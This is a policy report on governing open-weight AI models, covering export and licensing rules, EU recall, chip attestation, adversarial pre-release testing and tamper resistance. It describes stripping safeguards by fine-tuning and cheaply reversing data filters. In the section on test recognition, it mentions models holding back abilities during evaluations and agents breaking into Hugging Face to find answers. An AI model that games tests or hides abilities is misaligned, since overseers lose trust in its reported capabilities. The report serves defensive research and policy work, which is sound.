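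### Customer checks by cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

The proposal would have had little effect on a model like K3. The reporting duty concerned training, and someone who downloads K3 does not need to train a large model. Running K3 or removing its safeguards takes far less computing power than creating it. The identity checks would have helped investigators trace a foreign customer after an attack, but the proposal did not cover American customers.

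A drafter reviving the idea for published weights would need to base it on the computing power needed to run a dangerous model. For K3, that would mean checks on anyone renting about 20 H100s. Many ordinary businesses and university departments rent that many, so the check should require only a verified name, a payment record and a contact who answers in an emergency. Asking each of them what they were computing would be excessive.

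### Products, licences and liability

Companies that build K3 into products are easier to find than private users, because they have customers, offices and bank accounts. A regulator can require a bank to test its loan software, or a hospital to test its triage tool, whichever model the product uses. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can order the company to replace it. These rules do not stop someone from using K3 at home to write malicious software.

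Liability gives these companies a financial reason to be careful. Gomes lists product liability under the EU's revised directive for companies that deploy modified models, and civil and criminal liability for people who cause foreseeable harm through misuse. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that sells an app built on K3 could be liable, while a hobbyist who uploads an altered version would not be. Criminal law covers an attacker who uses that version, but the police must first identify the attacker, and by then the harm has already occurred.

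Licence terms reach roughly the same companies as product rules. Moonshot's licence for its earlier K2 model required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Sharma. Both clauses serve Moonshot's commercial interests, but a developer could use similar terms for safety, for example by requiring large hosts to run a filter and switch to corrected versions within a week.

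Normally, only the rights holder can enforce a licence. If Moonshot doesn't care that a host has removed the safeguards, no regulator can sue on its behalf. A law could make the safety clause mandatory and let a regulator enforce it directly, but it would be simpler to put the duty on hosts by statute.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, and therefore to train and serve its next model. It would not remove existing copies of K3 or stop anyone from running them.

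Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of having already got around the chip controls. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the allegation. If it is true, a listing would add another restriction to those Moonshot had already avoided.

Financial sanctions would go further, as they could bar Americans from paying Moonshot or making contracts with it. Because K3's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot, sanctions could leave a large American host with no legal way to get one. Smaller hosts and private users need no agreement, so they could keep using the model.

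Diplomacy has also limited the use of these tools. In June, before K3 appeared, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In July, Uren thought some listings seemed certain, but in early September Sharma still described the administration as weighing them. A penalty that depends on trade talks is a weak deterrent for a developer deciding whether to publish.

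### How export law treats a published file

US export rules generally do not cover technology or software that is already public, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. This is because a licence to send a file abroad has no purpose once foreigners can download it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 followed the same approach. It created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required a licence to export them to any country, with an exception for companies based in 18 close allies. It did not control open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its most advanced weights to one Indian company, but not to publish them worldwide.

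The rule never had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The formal rescission, which removed the category for model weights, came only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

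China's draft export controls make a similar distinction. In October, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted technology that open-source releases have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If China adopts the draft as written, it could affect how Moonshot releases a successor to K3 but would not affect K3 itself.

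Another article in Just Security argues that extending export controls to open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy the core of open access. It adds that such controls would do little about domestic misuse. Both points are strong, and the controls would also come late for a model that is already public.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints. In November the Commerce Department targeted one such chokepoint, the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments.

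Cloud computing has traditionally fallen outside the department's export rules, so the November rule controls the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

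"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. That is 38 times the number needed to hold one copy of K3. The rule could therefore make it harder for Moonshot to train a large model or serve millions of customers from a data centre in Malaysia. It was not designed to cover someone who runs a single copy, and it does not apply to a Brazilian or American company using K3 unless it has a Chinese parent.

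### What the EU could recall

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's weights. They allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

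Moonshot could restrict or withdraw K3 by closing its hosted service to European customers and taking down its official download page. Recall is harder to interpret. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure aimed at getting the system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Returning a file is pointless if the sender keeps a copy, and Moonshot cannot disable copies on other people's machines.

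A recall of an open-weight model is most sensibly read as a duty to take specified steps. Moonshot might have to publish a warning, ask users to delete the weights, offer a safer replacement, and instruct the large hosts with which it has agreements to stop serving K3 in Europe. The Commission should judge Moonshot on whether it took those steps, because if compliance required that no copy remain in use, every such recall would end in a fine.

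The Commission would also have trouble with altered versions. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk and places the heaviest duties on its provider. Gomes points out that under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes very little computing, so the modification that produced the most dangerous version of K3 would probably not count as significant.

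National authorities can reach some of the copies that the Commission cannot reach through Moonshot. They can order a company to withdraw or recall a product that contains AI and presents a risk. This would cover a European business that had built K3 into its app, but private copies would remain.

### Moving control into the chips

Gomes would leave the weights open and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. Gomes argues that if people lose legal access to a model and get no supervised alternative, some will use unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled chips, and regulators will see less than before. Poorer countries would lose the most, because they can adapt a published model but cannot afford to train their own.

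The second step is that researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models, through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Gomes concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the underlying weakness, and that controls should instead apply to the machines people use to alter and run models.

The main technique is attestation, in which a chip proves what it is doing. In a typical design, the chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot extract. When a job starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and the model, signs it with the key, and sends it to someone who can check it against a list. Gomes mentions FlexHEG, a proposal to build such checks into AI chips. The system could log training runs, limit the computing power available to unidentified jobs, and detect chips that have left the country where they are supposed to be.

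With this in place, a regulator could do something close to a recall by taking K3 off the list of approved models. Chips in large data centres would then no longer run it at full speed. An altered version would have a new fingerprint that was not on the list, so the system's effectiveness would depend on the default for unknown files. Letting them run freely would make evasion easy, while restricting them would require every researcher who adapts a model to get some form of approval.

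Gomes's evidence that restriction displaces risk is suggestive but thin. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people ignore workplace bans, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if open weights became harder to get. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This supports the claim that controls push trade underground, but it also counts against hardware controls, because smugglers would have a new reason to sell chips that lack them.

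The civil liberties problem is serious, since a chip that reports on its owner's work could become a tool for surveillance or censorship. Gomes treats the protection of civil liberties as one of the problems that any such system has to solve, along with older chips and the difficulty of running attestation on a large scale. A drafter could start with four conditions:

- The checks apply only to chips in large data centres, never to personal computers.
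- The chip proves that a job meets a rule without revealing prompts, answers or private data.
- The government publishes the rules and the list of restricted models, and an independent court can review both.
- Nobody can add a new restriction remotely without a legal order and notice to the owner.

Someone also has to hold the keys and keep the list. Few countries would accept chips that the US or Chinese government could restrict at will, so Gomes proposes an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Governments that currently accuse each other of theft would have to negotiate for years to set one up.

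The most damaging objection is that many models don't need special hardware. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device. Gomes acknowledges the problem and describes free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run compressed models on consumer machines, away from any cloud monitoring. Even gpt-oss-120b needs only one data-centre chip. Limiting checks to large data centres protects private computing but misses all of these models. Extending the checks to laptops would catch more models, but few democracies should accept the resulting loss of privacy.

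The size a model must be to pose a danger also shrinks over time. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Gomes cites. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware, and some came from smaller models becoming much more capable. An ability that now requires running K3 on 20 H100s may need only a single chip within a few years.

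Hardware controls also take effect slowly. Hedlin reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. Companies keep data-centre chips for years, so even if every new chip had attestation from tomorrow, people could run several more generations of open models on the old ones. Governments could reasonably begin with the largest new data centres, where owners already track their machines closely, and treat attestation as a control over future models at K3's scale.

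## Testing a model before its weights are published

Recalls and new generations of chips can't undo the release of a dangerous model, so a developer has to find out beforehand what other people could do with it. Some of them will remove its safeguards, train it further or connect it to better tools.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

To estimate how much harm an open-weight model could do, developers have often sent it unsafe requests and counted how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer releases, not one that an attacker has trained to be better at a harmful task.

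Refusals can also hide how much a model knows. When OpenAI asked gpt-oss-120b for long written answers about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused. A version that OpenAI altered to comply and trained further in biology scored above the human expert baseline.

A test for open weights therefore has to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could cause with the model after modifying it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this approach but says it is still unclear how to make such estimates rigorously.

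### The steps of a worst-case test

1. Name the harms and the people who might cause them. "Biological risk" is too vague to test, but "helping a novice make a known virus" is not.
2. Fix the thresholds before anyone sees a score. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends lower thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't add protections later.
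3. Test the original model, and count refusals separately from failures.
4. Give a capable team a stated budget of money, computing power and time to adapt the model and its tools. Then test the result.
5. Compare both versions with existing models and with ordinary tools such as web search, to estimate the marginal risk.
6. Have outsiders repeat the most important tests, with full access to the weights.
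7. Record the margin of uncertainty, including what the team did not try.

The fifth step sometimes needs human volunteers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Such a trial measures how much a model helps a particular kind of person, so the result could be very different for trained virologists.

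The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer whose model passes should therefore make a narrower claim than "the model is below the threshold", such as "our team spent $2 million and three months and did not reach the threshold".

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b

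The most complete public example is the study Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI before the company published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

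The researchers acted as attackers, using OpenAI's best internal training methods on a near-final version of the model. They first made a version that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it could also run commands on a computer. OpenAI did not release the altered models and published only an outline of how it made them.

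OpenAI had already set its threshold for "High" biological capability, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help that allows them to create known biological threats. The main reference point was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
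|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
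| Professional hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both failed every one without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped substantially in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on the four outside tests.

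The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The score on professional hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and web browsing rarely did. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or stopping too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Three other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

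Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

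The study supports that decision reasonably well. OpenAI gave its imagined attacker better methods than almost any real one would have had, and because it did not adapt the rival open models, it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond what they offered. But the comparison with o3 is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the altered model was generally no more capable than o3, which was below the threshold, but not how far below the threshold either model was. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the gap may have been small.

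The researchers also acknowledge that their specialist training data was small and incomplete, their tools were fairly simple, and some results were noisy. They warn against judging a release only by its marginal risk, because small increases add up.

### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone this kind of adversarial training before release. Governments now test the leading open models, but the main published results from 2026 are for unmodified versions.

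| Model | Weights published | Date of government report | Main cyber finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 23 July | Above GLM-5.2, well below the best US models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 8 December | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks |

The first report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it rented. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

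CAISI tested the models only with their built-in refusals in place. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they show only how easily someone can misuse the models through prompts.

Tests of whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests gave mixed results. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build an attack step by step when no bad purpose was stated. The safety non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled ordinary technical work more than open requests for help with a crime. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, which is good for safety but leaves its cyber ability unmeasured.

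Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that governments reported on before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the release. The two institutes tested K3 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

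The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a stated margin of 0.9 points, so small differences between separate rounds of testing deserve little weight.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level at hacking, although neither model completed the hardest simulated network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. A skilled team might get better results by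 adapting the model, and anyone could already download the weights by the time AISI published its result.

In August, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before the release. This is a clear improvement on how Z.ai handled GLM-5.2, for which it published no safety framework. But stronger refusals would do little against someone who trains them away, so the more useful question for those partners was what a modified GLM-5.3 could do.

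### Profiling the attacker

All these results depend on who the tester assumes will use the model, and developers describe that person inconsistently. The AI company Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and several do not describe a user at all.

James Zhang's threat actor taxonomy, which he put online in August 2026, would require developers to specify six attributes of a threat actor before testing. Each attribute has four or five tiers with fairly concrete definitions. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of expertise and time. The table expands this example into a full profile for a cyberattack, using illustrative tiers.

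| Attribute | Tier | What it means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Intermediate: can run a model on its own machines | Use existing tools and models that others have already modified |
| Prior domain knowledge | Skilled: can carry out and troubleshoot an attack | Recruit testers with real security experience |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: two to four people do everything | Keep the team to four |
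| Operational infrastructure | General: only what the public can buy or download | Allow rented computers but no private network |
| Financial capacity | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Cap spending at $50,000 |
| Time horizon | Enduring: more than six months | Allow many attempts |

The last two rows make a large difference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so $50,000 pays for more than a thousand attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in five attempts, 63% in a hundred and over 99.9% in a thousand. A test that stops after five attempts would therefore make this group look nearly harmless.

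The group could realistically make a thousand attempts only where failure has no consequences, such as when it is looking for flaws in software it has downloaded. On a hospital's live network, the first few failures might alert the staff. The profile should state how many attempts the group could make before someone noticed.

The group in the first row cannot modify a model's weights, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The developer should therefore give the group the best modified version that someone else might plausibly share, rather than test only the original.

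One attacker profile is never enough for testing an open-weight model, because publication makes the model available to every kind of actor. A developer that wanted an easy pass could also choose a weak profile. In Zhang's terms, OpenAI's imagined attacker was at the "expert" tier for technical skill and the "high" tier for money, which covers $1 million to $10 million. That is a suitable upper profile, though OpenAI did not specify how many people the attacker had or how long they could work. The extremist cell would be a useful second profile, since it is cheaper to test and there are probably more such groups than well-funded expert teams.

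The taxonomy is useful mainly because it makes results comparable. It does not establish which groups exist, what they want, or how much risk is acceptable, so the developer still needs advice from people who study terrorism and crime.

### Abilities that appear after release

The biggest weakness of any pre-release test is that people later find better ways to use the same weights. Casper and colleagues call this hidden potential a "capability overhang" and cite research in which a little further training and longer reasoning made a model far more capable than it was under default test conditions. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, before such methods were widely known, so its testers could not have included them.

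Agents may be especially easy to improve in this way. AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, the cause may be a lack of security skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. Better software around the model can help with planning without changing the weights. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw in their cyber tests were planning failures, so their reassuring result is probably less durable than it seemed in August 2025.

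A developer can allow for later improvement by requiring a safety margin, the distance between the threshold and the estimated worst case. With all quantities measured on the same capability scale:

margin after m months = T − (C + a + u + g × m)

Suppose the threshold, T, is 100 points and the original model's score, C, is 60. The adapting team adds 15 points (a), the allowance for measurement error is 8 points (u), and new methods and tools are expected to add one point a month (g).

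| Stage | Estimated worst case | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Original model as tested | 60 | 40 |
| After the team adapts it | 75 | 25 |
| With the allowance for error | 83 | 17 |
| 6 months after release | 89 | 11 |
| 12 months after release | 95 | 5 |
| 18 months after release | 101 | −1 |

The real margin on release day is 17 points, though testing the shipped model alone would show a comfortable 40. The margin runs out after 17 months, or after eight and a half if later methods add two points a month.

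Nobody knows g in advance, and progress is more likely to come in jumps than at a steady rate. A developer could estimate g roughly by retesting an open model from a year or two ago with today's tools and training methods. If the old model gained 20 points in 18 months, the developer would need strong reasons to assume that its new model will gain only five.

The threshold can also change. When defenders fix a class of software flaw or laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, an ability that was alarming at release becomes less useful to an attacker. A developer could reasonably count such defences once they are in place, but not while they are only promised.

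The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. Retesting when outsiders invent a better method would also be useful. The developer can't recall published weights, but can use the results to warn defenders and correct the estimate of g for the next model.

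### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, according to the same framework. These problems distort results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than usual or hold back an ability, which makes it look safer than it is. A model that finds the answers online, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face, looks more capable than it is.

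Cheating is the easier problem to reduce. For the gpt-oss hacking puzzles, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and pages that mentioned the puzzles by name. It saw no cheating through the browser afterwards.

An ability that a model holds back is harder to detect. The adapting team in step four can help, because training a model to succeed at a task makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. A large jump in performance after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Testers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity when it fails at a task that should be easy for it. None of these checks is conclusive, so testers should increase u in the margin calculation to allow for hidden ability.

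### Time and cost

Running an existing test is cheap compared with building a model. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $850 with Claude Opus 4.6, not counting staff. New tests cost more because they need experts. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out laboratory procedures they had used, selected 52 of the procedures, and recruited 12 more experts to set a human baseline.

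Adapting the model is the expensive part of testing, since a developer simulating an attacker with millions of dollars has to spend a comparable amount. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive, because even one type of attack has many settings, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another.

A developer can save money by starting with the cheap tests. If the original model scores far below both the threshold and existing open models, a brief attempt at adapting it may be enough. Spending the full budget makes sense for a model near the frontier or close to a threshold. Small developers could share test sets and a team to do the adapting, and a company that builds on someone else's published model could start from the original model's results.

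Lack of time often limits testing more than lack of money. The two governments produced their preliminary report on K3 within a week of its launch, but CAISI's fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 came 22 days after the weights were public. A two-week delay like Z.ai's is long enough to run some existing tests, but probably too short for outsiders to adapt the model and test it, and for the developer to respond. Developers could avoid much of the delay by giving outside testers secure access to a near-final version, as long as the testers repeat the key tests on the final weights.

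## Building limits into the weights that survive release

If tests show that a modified version of a model would be dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to make the model harder to modify. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards, or restore an ability the developer withheld, by changing its weights. Developers can try to increase it by filtering the model's training text, removing knowledge from the finished model, or training the model to resist retraining. So far only changes to the original training have helped much, and a skilled attacker with the right data can still undo them with little effort.

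### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may therefore still be able to explain it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that this later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and that abilities are extremely hard to remove once acquired.

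Once users can change a model's weights, keeping a subject out of its training could be a longer-lasting limit than training it to refuse. An attacker can teach a model to comply with few examples, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes good teaching material as well as computing power.

### Filtering the training data step by step

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a fairly harmless stand-in, the knowledge tested by a set of exam questions called WMDP-Bio. Their method had six steps:

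1. Collect examples of the unwanted knowledge, in this case 24,453 scientific documents.
2. Have a language model extract a list of telltale terms from them, such as "pathogen".
3. Search every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in, which settled the matter for about 92% of them.
4. Send the rest to a classifier trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and remove what it flags.
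5. Train the main model on what remains, repeating some text so that the total amount stays the same.
6. Compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on everything.

The main model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as that training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list flagged, including many harmless documents about biology.

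When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the hazardous topics. They also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those other defences. Many businesses fine-tune models with no bad intent, and they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

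Ten thousand steps may not deter an attacker, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Once someone shares such data, however, other attackers can use it at almost no cost.

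### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too. It reused its GPT-4o filters and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. When neither model refused, they performed about equally well in biology.

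This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, halving the collection still leaves about fifty copies to learn from, whereas the strict filter tried to remove them all. The comparison was also loose, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but developers often don't report how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell why a filter failed. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside, which is that an attacker might also gain little just by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

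Another possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. The evidence on size is encouraging but comes from small models. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could remove a few words about *E. coli* from an article about growing vegetables and keep the rest. Their largest model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, but Kimi K3 is more than 1,500 times larger than the largest model they tried.

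A model released with little knowledge of a subject may still learn it quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. At about one billion parameters, undoing filtering alone took 0.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. Undoing both measures took 20 times as much, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

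That is a tiny fraction of the 305 million tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers, which can improve as a model picks up the papers' style and vocabulary. A rule requiring resistance to "a million tokens of retraining" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test.

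Filtering was also cheap to reverse in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public, so an attacker would not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope for. But models that had not seen a family of viruses did not learn about it from other families, so restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could make filtering harder to reverse.

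### Unlearning and training against tampering

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to start again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge after training, an approach called unlearning. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model to produce scrambled internal activity on hazardous text and the same activity as before on other text. Another, circuit breaking, diverts the internal activity that hazardous text normally causes. Both can make a model perform badly on the unwanted subject, but much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights, and a little retraining brings it back.

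Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that retraining fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into two strategies. Anchoring makes harmful training ineffective. For example, the developer simulates an attacker's first few training steps and adjusts the weights until those steps achieve little. Self-destruction lets the harmful training work but is meant to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker gets a model that complies but is useless.

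The early versions, from 2023 and 2024, seemed promising in their inventors' own tests. Other researchers then overturned the results for two of the best known, TAR and RepNoise, by changing details of the attack such as the random seed or the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that the best defences last only several hundred training steps in outsiders' tests, although inventors often report thousands.

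Evaluations from 2026 give developers little reason to rely on the current versions of these methods. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found the defences added after pretraining largely unsuccessful. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge the methods' flaws but say it is far too early to dismiss them, and they are right that more research could help.

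Zloczower and colleagues tested whether six defences could withstand prolonged harmful training. They applied each defence to four open-weight models and trained the defended models for three passes over 9,000 harmful questions and answers. They repeated this at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528.

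One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where it kept harmfulness below 0.07. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary Zephyr. In some other runs, the attacker succeeded in making the model harmful but the model lost some of its general ability, so self-destruction partly worked.

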